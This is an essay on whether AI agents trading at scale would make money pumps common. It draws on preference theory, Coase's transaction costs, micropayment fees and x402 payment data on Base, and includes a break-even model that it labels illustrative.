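# Whether AI agents trading at scale make money pumps common

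## What is a money pump, and why might AI agents make one easier to run?

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent, that returns the agent to its starting goods with less money. The idea dates from the 1950s, and philosophers have used it mostly to argue about rationality. If a stranger could drain a person's savings through trades the person willingly made, something seems to be wrong with that person's preferences. People who have looked for real cases have found few. AI agents, meaning programs that search, negotiate and pay on a user's behalf, might make money pumps easier to run because they could trade with other programs, far more often than people do and at far lower cost.

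### Preferences, cycles and coherence

An agent prefers one thing to another if it ranks that thing higher when comparing the two. We can say that software has preferences in this sense without a theory of what it wants. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) treats preferences as facts about how a system would choose between two options, and a counterparty sees only the system's choices.

An agent has a preference cycle when it prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. No set of scores can represent these preferences, because B would have to score higher than A, C higher than B, and A higher than C. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) makes this point using pizza toppings.

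Rules that look sensible can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose a purchasing agent compares three blocks of rented computing time, two at a time, and prefers whichever is better on at least two of speed, memory and reliability. From best to worst, the blocks rank C, B, A on speed; B, A, C on memory; and A, C, B on reliability. The agent then prefers B to A (speed and memory), C to B (speed and reliability) and A to C (memory and reliability), which forms a cycle.

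The usual standard for preferences without such faults is expected utility. Bales introduces it with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Weighting each payoff by its chance gives 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3, the bet's expected monetary value. Expected utility replaces the pounds with utilities, which measure how desirable the agent finds each outcome, and replaces the objective chances with the agent's own degrees of belief. For an act *a* and possible states of the world *s*:

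EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*, *a*)

Here Cr(*s*) is the agent's degree of belief in state *s*, and U(*s*, *a*) is the utility of the outcome if the agent does *a* in that state. An agent is coherent when its preferences and probabilities are consistent with maximizing a single expected utility function. It doesn't have to calculate expected utilities, as long as it chooses as if it did.

A representation theorem guarantees this for any agent whose preferences obey four axioms. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options. Transitivity requires that an agent which ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. Continuity requires that, given three options ranked from best to worst, the agent prefers a gamble between the best and the worst to the certainty of the middle one if the chance of the best is high enough, and prefers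 the middle one if that chance is low enough. Independence requires that an agent which prefers A to B still does so when both are mixed with the same chance of a third option. A preference cycle violates transitivity, but an agent with any of the six strict rankings of three goods can be coherent.

### The pump with three goods

Suppose the agent with the computing blocks has a premium of 50 cents for each of the three swaps, meaning that is the most it will pay to swap one good for another it prefers. It starts with A. An exploiter, the counterparty that profits from the inconsistency, holds B and C and makes three offers.

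| Offer | The agent gives | The agent gets | Total paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and $0.50 | B | $0.50 |
| 2 | B and $0.50 | C | $1.00 |
| 3 | C and $0.50 | A | $1.50 |

After the third swap, the agent has A again and is $1.50 poorer. The exploiter has B and C again and can start over. A hundred of these rounds, or laps, cost the agent $150.

The original money-pump story comes from a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, and is retold in *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), the fullest recent treatment. A dean has three contracts to offer: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate will give up $500 for the next higher title, but prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because the $1,000 difference is too much to give up. In Gustafsson's version, the dean charges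 $20 for each change of contract, so after three changes the candidate is back at the first contract and has lost $60.

Money-pump stories rely on two assumptions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry makes explicit for a stamp collector who pays 10 cents a swap. First, the collector must be able to rank combinations of stamps and money, such as "stamp C and 10 cents paid" against "stamp A and nothing paid". Second, however much the collector has already paid, they must still be willing to pay something for the next swap. The pump would stop if the amount they were willing to pay fell to zero as their losses grew.

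An agent escapes the standard money pump if it knows all three offers in advance and reasons back from the last. It makes the first swap, refuses the second, and keeps a good it prefers to the one it started with. Gustafsson shows that this foresight doesn't protect the agent when the offers come in a different order. In his "Upfront Money Pump", the agent pays at once to keep what it has, because it foresees that refusing would lead it to trade its way to something it likes less.

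### Dutch books, bad bargains and frauds

A Dutch book, one of several ways of losing money that resemble a money pump, is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own stated probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its denial to degree 0.51. It will therefore pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays, so the agent spends $1.02 to receive $1. The agent loses because its probabilities add up to more than 1, and the bookmaker can sell it both bets at once, without a cycle of trades that brings the same goods back.

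A bad bargain is a single trade at a poor price. An agent that pays $80 for a $60 keyboard has overpaid, but it still has the keyboard. The victim of a money pump loses money and gains nothing in return, even by its own ranking of the goods.

With people, it can be hard to tell a money pump from a purchase. In *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, one participant proposed casinos as a real pump, since habitual gamblers want to keep their money and also want to place the losing bet. Others answered that gamblers are paying for excitement, much as cinema-goers pay for a film. One participant complained that this argument can explain away any pump, by claiming that the victim enjoys the swaps. The argument is harder to make when an AI agent spends a user's money, since the user doesn't enjoy three swaps between blocks of computing time.

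In a money pump, every good is as described and the agent gets each thing it asked for, whereas fraud depends on the seller lying about the goods or the terms. Gustafsson also requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance, arguing that losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. That restriction suits an argument about rationality, but a seller in a real market has no reason to announce its next two offers. The practical question can therefore fairly include agents that judge each trade on its own.

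### What a pump needs

The stories assume that the exploiter already has much of what a pump requires. The dean, for instance, has heard from "a little birdie" exactly which contract the candidate prefers in each pair. Outside the stories, a pump needs all of the following.

- **A cycle that persists.** The agent must still have the same preferences when the last offer of the lap arrives, and on the next lap.
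- **An exploiter who knows of it.** Someone must learn which swaps the agent will pay for, and that costs something. The probing cost is what an exploiter spends to discover an inconsistency before profiting from it.
- **Repeated offers.** One swap is only a sale. *Money Pump with Foresight* describes a pump that works through the exploiter's persistence.
- **Goods that can be traded back.** The exploiter must be able to return A to the agent in a condition the agent values as before. A meal or a haircut will not do.
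- **Transaction costs below the premiums.** A transaction cost is what it costs to find, agree, pay for and enforce one trade, apart from the price. If it comes to 60 cents a swap, a 50-cent premium is worth nothing to the exploiter.
- **A victim that neither notices nor runs out of money.**

### The charge that pumps are contrived

Critics call this combination contrived. People often have inconsistent preferences, and repeat purchases and resale are common too, but it is hard to think of a case where all six conditions hold together. The person who opened the LessWrong thread had tried on and off for months to find a convincing example and failed. Bank overdraft fees, Weight Watchers and the exploitation of addiction came close, but they looked like swindles or personal failings. The nearest candidate in the replies was an acquaintance who would buy a games console, find he could not pay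 the rent, sell the console at a loss and do much the same a few months later. Other participants saw this as only poor budgeting or extreme impatience.

Participants in the thread also offered some explanations. Finding a cycle takes effort, and that may outweigh what an exploiter gains from the few times around it before the victim catches on. People care little about consistency in the abstract but change their behaviour once they have lost money. One participant pointed to penny auctions, where customers seem to gradually work out what is happening to them and leave. These are forum users' conjectures with little data behind them, though they fit the scarcity of cases.

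*Against Dutch Book Arguments* (2016) argues that deliberate pumping is rare because most of the people anyone deals with are neutral or cooperative. It makes an exception for investment markets, where it advises traders to remove exploitable inconsistencies as they notice them. That exception is relevant to AI agents because a market full of programs that buy and sell for profit is more like an investment market than like everyday dealings between people.

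Gustafsson does not rebut the charge, because his argument does not need pumps to be likely. If a set of preferences would force an agent to be exploited in some possible situation, he counts those preferences as irrational in every situation. His book is therefore strong evidence that cyclic preferences can be exploited, but not evidence of how often they are. He also answers the objection that a pump might cost its victim very little. Any payment for something the agent could have kept for free is enough for his argument, but a claim about commerce requires larger losses.

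Defenders of the practical worry argue that a victim may not catch on and walk away after a round or two, because many exploiters can each take a little over years without any single relationship looking suspicious. If 200 sellers each ran one lap a year on the agent with the 50-cent premium, it would lose $1.50 per lap, or $300 a year. The sellers would not even need to know about the cycle. Each could specialize in one swap, A for B, B for C or C for A, and charge a fee to a customer who seemed satisfied with the trade.

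The reply works best against the condition that the victim must not notice, but the other conditions still apply. The goods must still come back, and each trade must still cost less than it earns. A victim can also track its total spending instead of its dealings with each seller, which would reveal the losses even if they were spread across many small exploiters. Competition may also shrink the losses, since a rival can offer the same swap for 10 cents. Gustafsson replies that competition would cut each exploiter's profit but the victims would still lose their money. That is true, but at 10 cents a swap, a lap of three swaps costs the victim 30 cents instead of $1.50.

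### The argument from agent commerce

The worry about AI has an older source in an argument that Bales sets out, inspired by Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The argument is that sufficiently capable AI systems will behave as if they maximize expected utility, because agents that do otherwise are open to sure losses, and capable systems will not leave themselves open to sure losses. This raises the question of who would inflict the losses. One possible answer is other AI agents, through trade. Commerce between AI agents also suggests a stronger claim, that money pumps will become an ordinary hazard of the market. That claim needs seven premises.

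1. AI agents trade often, and meet repeated offers from the same counterparties or from similar ones.
2. The goods they trade are fungible (one unit is as good as another), so an agent can trade back to where it began.
3. Probing is cheap: a counterparty can discover an agent's inconsistencies for less than it will earn from them.
4. Trades cost almost nothing to carry out.
5. The agents have exploitable inconsistencies.
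6. Nothing else bounds the losses, such as a loss cap, which limits the total an agent can lose in a period whatever trades it accepts.
7. Losses select for coherence. Owners retrain or replace the agents that lose money, or give them less to trade with, and the agents that remain are more coherent.

Premises 1 to 6 together support the conclusion that money pumps become common. With premise 7, they also support the conclusion that trade pushes AI systems towards coherent preferences.

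Each premise can fail separately. Agents might trade millions of times a day in things they use up at once, such as electricity or answers to queries, in which case premise 1 holds but premise 2 fails. Trades might be nearly free while probing stays expensive because an agent's owner blocks counterparties that make odd offers, and a pump is profitable only if the premiums collected cover the cost of both. Premise 5 has to be tested with experiments on language models, and not every inconsistency satisfies it. An agent that cannot compare A with B may take either one when offered a swap, so an exploiter might give up B for A and never get the profitable trade. Gustafsson calls such pumps non-forcing and thinks they are implausible as money-making schemes.

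Premise 7 doesn't follow from the other premises, because an owner who discovers that an agent is losing money can set a spending limit without changing its preferences. It also relies on a link between avoiding sure losses and maximizing expected utility that philosophers dispute, as the title of *there are no coherence theorems* shows. And it is in tension with premise 5. If losses quickly made agents coherent, there would soon be few left to exploit, and pumps would be common only for a while. One participant in the LessWrong thread said the same about human victims, who in the end "go broke or wise up". For both conclusions to hold over a long period, new agents with new inconsistencies would have to enter the market at least as fast as losses corrected the old ones.

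## When does a money pump pay once trading is cheap?

When people trade with each other, the premiums from a money pump rarely cover the cost of running it. The trader would have to find a customer, agree three contracts and make three deliveries to collect $1.50. The argument that agent commerce will make money pumps common assumes that AI agents will bring the cost of a trade close to zero. How far they can reduce it depends on what makes up the cost.

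### Coase's transaction costs

The idea of transaction costs comes from the economist Ronald Coase. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), he asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production, and answered that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out prices, and the two sides have to negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A firm avoids part of this cost by replacing many contracts with one, in which a worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), Coase also listed the costs of inspecting purchases and settling disputes.

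Coase added that an exchange doesn't take place if it would cost more than it would gain. He was thinking of useful exchanges, whose loss makes an economy poorer, but the rule applies to harmful ones too. Transaction costs therefore accidentally protect traders with inconsistent preferences, and lowering those costs removes some of that protection.

Coase's account of the firm suggests that cheaper trading would also lead companies to trade more often. A company that rents its computing under a one-year contract makes one trade a year, which is too few to complete a money pump's cycle. If trading became so cheap that the company bought computing by the minute from whoever offered the best terms, it would make thousands of trades, giving an exploiter thousands of chances to make an offer.

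### How AI agents could make trades cheaper

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) applies Coase's account to AI agents. It argues that agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost, whereas much of this work now takes human labour. An agent can ask for many quotes at once, compare them, and keep watching the market afterwards.

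AI agents also change bargaining. Standard models assume that people want to finish quickly because their time is scarce, but an agent is limited mainly by computing power. It can start early, run many negotiations at once and keep them open for months. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in summer 2027. An exploiter's software could likewise keep making offers long after a human swindler had given up.

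The chapter offers economic reasoning but no measurements of its own, so it supports claims about whether transaction costs will rise or fall, but not by how much. It gives reasons to expect both less and more exploitation. Many people choose phone contracts that don't suit how they use their phones, and firms profit from the mismatch. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to choose more rationally, which would make such mistakes less profitable to exploit. They also expect the incentive to exploit agents' decision rules to grow as agents handle more trade, much as website owners try to game search rankings. Both could happen at once. Whether users lose less overall depends on whether agents are more consistent than the people they act for.

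Cheap trading could also bring back some of the costs it removes. When AI makes it easy to write a tailored job application, employers receive far more of them, and picking the right candidate gets harder. Agents could similarly overwhelm one another with offers. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond to this congestion with charges or limits, and they cite a service from the internet company Cloudflare that lets website owners charge agents for crawling their sites. A charge for each offer would be a new transaction cost, and it would fall heavily on an exploiter who has to make many offers to find a victim.

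Firms may also make their prices harder to compare because agents are good at comparing them. The internet mostly failed to remove price differences between sellers, though many economists had expected it to. Prices that are hard to compare would help an exploiter, since a victim that can't tell what a swap costs elsewhere has less reason to refuse it.

Closed platforms could make money pumps either harder or easier to run. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform supplies to its visitors. A platform's own agent may steer users towards whatever profits the platform, and the platform may block outside agents. An unknown exploiter would then struggle to reach victims. But the platform itself would be well placed to exploit its users, because it sees every choice the agent makes and they can't easily leave.

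Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to catch on first in high-stakes markets where people already hire human agents, such as property and recruitment. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a published comment on their chapter, Rothschild finds this convincing for the early stages. But he thinks that once firms rebuild their work around agents, the returns may come from low-stakes, high-volume trades, such as small pieces of content that machines buy for less than a cent. Such trades are impractical for people. They also suit a money pump better than property does, because nobody reviews a payment of half a cent.

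Rothschild is less sure that communication will become cheap. Messages between agents could cost almost nothing, but large platforms can keep the cost up, and keep their customers, by restricting which agents may communicate. He also argues that AI agents should be compared with the people they replace rather than with an all-knowing ideal. By that standard, an agent that loses $1.50 on a lap may still be good value to a user who would otherwise have spent an hour shopping. This is a reason to use agents, but it doesn't make pumps less likely, because the exploiter makes the same profit either way. His distinction between agents that present options and agents that complete purchases is more relevant to pumps, since only an agent that completes purchases can go through a whole lap without anyone looking.

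### What payments and negotiations cost

Card fees still make small trades expensive for an ordinary online seller. Stripe, a large payment processor, charges 2.9% plus 30 cents for a standard online card payment in the United States, according to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), so a 50-cent payment costs the seller about 31 cents. Debit cards have a fixed cost too. The fee that goes to the bank that issued the card averaged 34 cents in 2024, on an average payment of $46.32, according to the Federal Reserve's *Average Debit Card Interchange Fee by Payment Card Network*. For large banks, regulation caps this fee at 21 cents plus 0.05% of the payment, with another cent for fraud prevention, which allows about 22 cents on a 50-cent payment.

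These prices are well above the cost of moving the money, so card fees could fall a long way without any new technology. The law firm Orrick (2026), summarizing a Federal Reserve report, puts the average cost of authorizing, clearing and settling a debit payment at 4.1 cents for banks subject to the cap.

Software can already make payments at much lower cost. x402 is a protocol that lets a program pay over the web with a stablecoin, a digital token designed to hold a fixed value, here usually one US dollar. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The agent requests a paid item from a server, which replies with its terms and the web's dormant status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent signs an authorization for the transfer. An intermediary called a facilitator submits this to a blockchain and pays the network's fee, known as gas, and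 the server delivers the item. Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* notes that the parties need no account or subscription, so two programs with no previous contact can trade immediately.

The cryptocurrency company Coinbase runs a facilitator that handles 1,000 blockchain transactions a month for free and charges a tenth of a cent for each one after that. PayAI's *Facilitator Pricing* lists the same price after 10,000 free payments. Coinbase can also settle thousands of payments in one blockchain transaction, which spreads the fee across all of them. The blockchain Base has no minimum payment, according to its *accepting payments*, and a price can be a fraction of a cent.

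Those prices may not cover the cost of running the service. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. From only 39 sampled receipts, they estimated that facilitators spent about $355,583 on gas for these payments, or 0.26 cents each. A second estimate, from 612 receipts spread across months and facilitators, is about 0.1 cents each. If facilitators stopped subsidizing payments, the price might rise to a few tenths of a cent, still about a hundredth of the card fee.

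Even a tiny fee can matter to someone trading on a tiny margin. When the largest facilitator started charging per payment on 1 January 2026, x402 volume on Base began its largest sustained fall. Some big operators wound down their wallets in the same month, and Ling and colleagues don't separate the effects of the two. They also found that about 85% of the payments stayed within a single wallet or a cluster of linked wallets, so the fall is weak evidence about ordinary buyers.

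The low price depends on which blockchain is used. *A402* (2026), a proposal for tying cryptocurrency payments to the delivery of a service, puts an x402 payment on Ethereum's main network at 23,530 units of gas. At the gas and currency prices it assumes, that is about 94 cents, three times the card fee. The proposed design opens a payment channel between buyer and seller for a total of $3.35 and makes individual payments outside the blockchain. Spread over 300 swaps, the channel would cost about 1.1 cents a swap.

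How the parties settle a swap matters as much as the fee schedule. These figures all assume that the agent hands over one good plus 50 cents, and that only the 50 cents passes through the payment system. If instead the goods are blocks of computing time, and the agent has to sell A for $40 and buy B for $40.50, the two payments cost about $2.93 in fees at Stripe's card rate, almost six times the premium. Checkout Page's *Stripe fees in 2026* lists a 1.5% rate for stablecoins, which would bring the fees to $1.21. Two x402 payments at a tenth of a cent each cost 0.2 cents whatever the goods are worth. A flat fee therefore allows money pumps that use ordinary sales and purchases of expensive goods, while a percentage fee would prevent them.

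Part of the saving comes from omitting dispute settlement, one of the items on Coase's list. A merchant on Stripe pays $15 for each disputed card payment and another $15 if it responds, according to Checkout Page. A single complaint would wipe out the exploiter's profit from many laps. Stablecoin Insider's *how to price an x402 api in usdc* warns sellers who might deliver to worthless customers that a settled stablecoin payment has no equivalent of the card networks' chargeback. The lack of chargebacks helps an exploiter, who receives the money.

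The cost of running the models is much less certain. Shahidi and colleagues treat computing power as the limit on an agent's bargaining, but they don't estimate what a negotiation costs. That cost is the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) multiplied by the price per token. If an exploiter's model used 5,000 tokens a swap at an assumed $2 per million, each swap would cost 1 cent to negotiate. With 50,000 tokens at an assumed $10 per million, it would cost 50 cents, the whole premium. Long negotiations with an expensive model could therefore cost the exploiter far more than the victim pays. But a pump doesn't need many long negotiations, because once the exploiter has found the cycle, a simple script can repeat the same three offers. The victim's owner also pays for the victim's side of the conversation.

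### A break-even model

The model below is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the economics literature. It uses the agent from the previous section, which pays a 50-cent premium on each of three swaps. Let *c* be the exploiter's cost per trade and *n* the number of swaps in a lap. The net gain per lap is

G = (sum of premiums) − *n* × *c*

After each lap, the agent goes on to another with probability *q*. The expected number of laps is 1 + *q* + *q*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *q*). If *P* is the probing cost,

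Expected profit = G/(1 − *q*) − *P*

At 60 cents a trade, the exploiter spends $1.80 to collect $1.50 and loses 30 cents on every lap. An agent that went through more laps would only add to the loss, so nobody starts the pump. At 1 cent a trade, the exploiter's gain per lap, G, is $1.47. With *q* = 0.9, the agent goes through ten laps on average, and the exploiter expects to take $14.70 before the cost of probing.

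| Cost per trade | Net gain per lap | Expected take at *q* = 0.9, before probing |
|---|---|---|
| 94¢ (x402 on Ethereum's main network) | −$1.32 | Not worth starting |
| 60¢ | −$0.30 | Not worth starting |
| 31.45¢ (Stripe's card rate) | $0.56 | $5.57 |
| 10¢ | $1.20 | $12.00 |
| 1¢ | $1.47 | $14.70 |
| 0.1¢ (x402 through Coinbase) | $1.50 | $14.97 |

The labelled rows count only the payment fee. A total of 1 cent a trade is hard to reach, because Coinbase's fee leaves only 0.9 cents for finding the victim, exchanging messages and transferring the good. But the result doesn't depend on reaching 1 cent, because most of the gain comes from getting the total down to 10 cents. Going from 10 cents to 1 cent adds $2.70 to the expected take, and going from 1 cent to a tenth of a cent adds only 27 cents. Card fees don't stop this pump either, as long as only the premium passes through the card network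 and nobody disputes a payment.

Cheaper payments expose agents with small premiums more than those with large ones. At Stripe's card rate, a premium below about 31 cents doesn't cover the fee. If the fee is a tenth of a cent, a 1-cent premium is enough. A lap of three swaps then earns 2.7 cents after fees, and ten laps earn 27 cents. Small inconsistencies become profitable to exploit, though no single agent yields much. A platform could make these small pumps unprofitable again by charging 5 cents an offer, which would take only 15 cents a lap from the pump with 50-cent premiums.

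Cheap trading alone doesn't make this pump profitable once the cost of probing is included. Suppose it costs $19 to find the cycle, a figure derived below. At 1 cent a trade, an exploiter with one victim expects to take $14.70 and loses $4.30 overall. Even if trades were free, the exploiter would still lose money, because ten laps bring in at most $15.00.

If two victims run the same model, and so share a cycle, the exploiter pays the $19 once and expects to take $29.40, for a profit of $10.40. It would break even if each trade cost about 18 cents. With 1-cent premiums, the exploiter would need 71 identical victims to recover the $19. An exploiter can rarely make this saving with human victims, because what it learns about one person's preferences may not hold for the next. Copies of a program are much more alike, although different instructions from their owners could give them different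 preferences.

### What cheap trading does for the victim

Lower trading costs can benefit the victim as well as the exploiter, so they do not necessarily make money pumps more common. A victim can use the same tools as the exploiter to compare offers, ask for a second opinion and take its business elsewhere. In the model, these responses lower the premiums and *q*, which can offset much of what the exploiter gains from a lower *c*.

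If the agent compares offers and finds rivals that charge 10 cents a swap, the exploiter has to match them, and a lap brings in only 27 cents after costs of 1 cent a trade. Ten laps then yield $2.70, so the exploiter needs eight victims instead of two to recover $19. This assumes that competing exploiters would undercut one another, which needs to be checked against the evidence on automated markets. Obfuscation would make undercutting less effective because the agent would struggle to find the 10-cent offers.

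A second opinion works differently, because it can end the pump. Suppose a second agent reviews each swap for 1 cent. Reviewing all three swaps in a lap costs 3 cents, while the lap would otherwise cost $1.50. But the agent doesn't know in advance which trades belong to a pump, so it has to pay for reviews of ordinary purchases too. If a review always caught a bad swap and saved 50 cents, reviewing every trade would pay only when more than one trade in 50 was part of a pump. Where pumps are rare, a sensible owner may skip the reviews, which leaves the agent exposed to the few exploiters there are.

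Checking the accounts occasionally takes less work. A reviewer can see that the agent holds A again with $1.50 less without judging whether B is better than A. Even a reviewer that runs the same model and has the same preference cycle would notice the loss, though it would probably approve all three swaps if asked to judge each one separately.

Cheap trading also makes it easier to leave, because an agent that needs no account to buy from one seller needs none to buy from another. This lowers *q*. If *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the average victim stays for two laps instead of ten, and the expected take at 1 cent a trade drops from $14.70 to $2.94. If the cheaper tools reduce *q* to about 0.73, an exploiter who collects through x402 at a tenth of a cent earns no more than one who collects by card from victims with *q* = 0.9. Nobody has measured *q* for real agents, so it is unclear whether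 the lower fees or the lower *q* would have the larger effect.

Leaving a seller protects the agent only if the exploiter can't come back under another name. Shahidi and colleagues expect that in markets full of agents, it will become harder to detect when one party controls many fake identities. An exploiter who used a new wallet for each offer could complete the cycle of trades even if the victim left each seller after one swap. To guard against this, an agent has to track its total spending or deal only with sellers whose identity someone has verified. Verification would add a cost to every trade, including those with honest sellers.

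An exploiter can profit even from agents that leave after one lap, if enough of them run the same model. If every agent notices the loss after a single lap and never returns, *q* is zero, and the exploiter takes $1.47 from each. Thirteen copies of the model bring in $19.11, which just covers the probing cost, and the money from every further copy is profit. An agent that leaves saves its owner's money but doesn't protect the other copies unless someone passes on the warning. If the warning reaches the company that makes the model and it corrects the inconsistency in every copy, the exploiter loses all its remaining victims at once and has to pay to find another cycle.

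## Do AI agents face repeated offers in goods they can trade back?

The exploiter in the break-even model always has A ready to hand back on the third swap. Few sellers to AI agents could have done this in 2026, because most recorded machine purchases were of information or computing, which the agents used up at once. Goods that can be traded back, such as digital tokens, often have a public price that an agent can check before paying for a swap.

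### What agents buy for people

Most shopping that retailers credit to AI still ends with a person paying. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to retail sites was 91% higher on Cyber Monday than a year earlier, but it doesn't give AI's share of visits or sales. That traffic consists of shoppers who clicked a link in an AI service, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026). Shopify's merchants received 6.6 times as many orders through AI channels over the Black Friday weekend as in 2025, according to etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026). The same article cites the analytics firm Quantum Metric, which found that automated shopping agents place far fewer orders than people do.

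The software company Salesforce predicted that AI would "influence" 21% of that week's online sales worldwide, according to IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026). Its survey suggests that agents complete far fewer purchases. About 31% of consumers had tried a personal agent, and only 8% had ever let AI buy something for them. The rest use AI mostly for research and finding deals, according to a Salesforce analyst quoted in KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*. A shopper who makes the payments themselves would have to approve all three swaps in a money pump's cycle, and would probably notice getting the first good back.

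### What software buys for itself

The small payments that software makes without asking anyone are better recorded, because x402 payments appear on public blockchains. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Base alone had carried more than 138 million of them by the third quarter of 2026, and that over 87% were for less than 10 cents. Developers give their agents a budget for computing power, live web data and code tools. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* lists typical sellers: Firecrawl charges one cent to extract the content of a web page, Browserbase sells browser sessions and Freepik sells image generation.

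These counts greatly overstate the trade. Ling and colleagues found that about 85% of the payments they examined stayed within one wallet or a linked cluster. Of the $44.1 million paid, at most $20.3 million could be genuine trade, because the rest provably never left the payer's own wallet or cluster. They could trace only $187,861 from an apparently independent buyer to a service in x402's main catalogue. According to Four Pillars, the data firm Artemis used a different method and classed 64% of x402 transactions between November 2025 and February 2026 as "gamed".

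Even genuine payments may not come from AI agents, since a scheduled script leaves the same record. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) tried to tell agents from scripts. He first removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers from $52.7 million in payments, which left $25.6 million. Under a loose test, he then counted a payer as an agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. A strict test also required months of activity, and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. Payers that met the strict test accounted for 0.6% of the remaining money, or roughly $150,000, and those that met the loose test for 7.5%, or roughly $1.9 million. Hodge puts the agents' spending in 2026 at only $5,000 to $11,000 a month. He acknowledges that his tests would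 miss an agent that keeps paying one service the same price.

AI agents' stablecoin payments leave little for an exploiter to take. They averaged about 4 cents in the busiest week of the year, according to iProUP's *Agentes de IA hicieron 66,3 millones de pagos con stablecoins*. Suppose an agent would pay a tenth of that, 0.4 cents, to swap one 4-cent good for another. With a fee of 0.1 cents per swap, a cycle of three swaps would earn the exploiter 0.9 cents, and ten cycles would earn 9 cents. At ten cycles per agent, the exploiter would need 212 identical victims to recover the $19 probing cost, even if agents could trade the goods back.

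Agents may spend much more on purchases that these records leave out. In *Agentic Payments from the Ground Up*, a study with Artemis, Visa distinguishes machine micropayments from consumer-sized purchases such as flights, which mostly go through card networks. Visa also says that agents reorder inventory and buy computing power for businesses. Its transaction figures cover only x402 and a newer machine-payment protocol, so they don't show how much agents spend on procurement.

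### Which goods can go back and forth

The table sorts the main kinds of purchase by one test: whether they keep their value when the agent hands them back.

| What the agent buys | Can it go back? | Could a pump run on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Search results, data, generated images | No, the buyer has already read or copied them | No |
| Computing time, advertising slots | Only until the reserved time begins | On advance bookings |
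| New goods from a shop | For a refund, or second-hand at a loss | Rarely |
| Second-hand goods | Yes, but each item is different and often loses value on resale | Rarely |
| Standard parts and materials | Yes, if unused | If the premium exceeds the cost of shipping |
| Subscriptions, tariffs, travel bookings | The agent can switch back to an earlier choice | Yes, through fees for each change |
| Digital tokens, securities | Yes | Yes, if the agent ignores the public price |

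Computing time, the running example, only partly passes the test. An hour of computing can't be traded back once it has passed, so the three blocks have to be reservations for a future date. An exploiter could repeat the cycle of trades many times before that date, but would then need new blocks. Crypto tokens are already used to buy and sell AI computing power (Wu, 2026, *Where AI meets blockchain*). A token representing a standard amount of computing could be traded many times before anyone used it.

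A customer can trade back a subscription contract, as in the story of the dean and the candidate, even though each month's service gets used up. If a provider charges for each change of plan, an agent with cyclic preferences among three plans can pay three fees and end up on the plan it started with. The provider needs no stock, and it may never learn that the agent's preferences are cyclic. Visa expects agents to manage subscriptions for people. Minimum contract periods would slow this pump down, and so would customers checking their bills.

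An exploiter could also lead an agent through a cycle of paid swaps in a consumable good before delivering it. A restaurant could charge an agent to change its order from soup to salad, from salad to pasta and from pasta back to soup before the kitchen starts cooking. x402 leaves little time for this, because the request, payment and delivery together take about a second.

Digital tokens are the easiest goods to trade back, and x402 buyers have bought them in bulk. Ling and colleagues link the protocol's first surge, in October 2025, to the launch of PING, a token that buyers created by paying for it. Hodge finds that speculation, much of it apparently in new tokens, made up a large part of x402 commerce in late 2025. Purchases then shifted to other services. Creating a token also takes only one purchase, and swaps between tokens happen mainly on exchanges, where trading software was active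 long before AI agents.

### Repeated purchases and repeated swaps

AI agents and scripts already buy from the same seller far more often than any person could. On Base, one wallet bought from one address 13.2 million times in 52 days, about three times a second, for around 0.7 cents each time, according to Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026). If the seller overcharged by a tenth of a cent per purchase, the buyer lost $13,200, but that wouldn't be a money pump. A money pump needs a cycle of trades, so the seller would also have to offer to take back what the agent holds and give it something else.

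Payment records track money but not goods, so they give only partial evidence of whether such swaps happen. Ling and colleagues found that money on Base flows almost entirely one way, from buyers to sellers. Their measure of two-way links was 0.025, where 1 would mean that every link ran both ways and 0 that two-way links were no more common than chance. So there can't be much trade in which an exploiter buys A back for cash. Direct swaps could still be happening, because in the three-good pump the agent pays 50 cents three times and the exploiter pays nothing.

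The services sold are better evidence against pumps, since buyers can't trade back most of those described above. The sellers also share few customers. Among the 40 largest recipients on Base, the typical pair had no payer in common. A pump split among many small exploiters, each making one swap in the cycle, would need the same agent to trade with several of them. But many of these recipients were paid from their own operators' wallets, so sellers with ordinary customers may share more of them.

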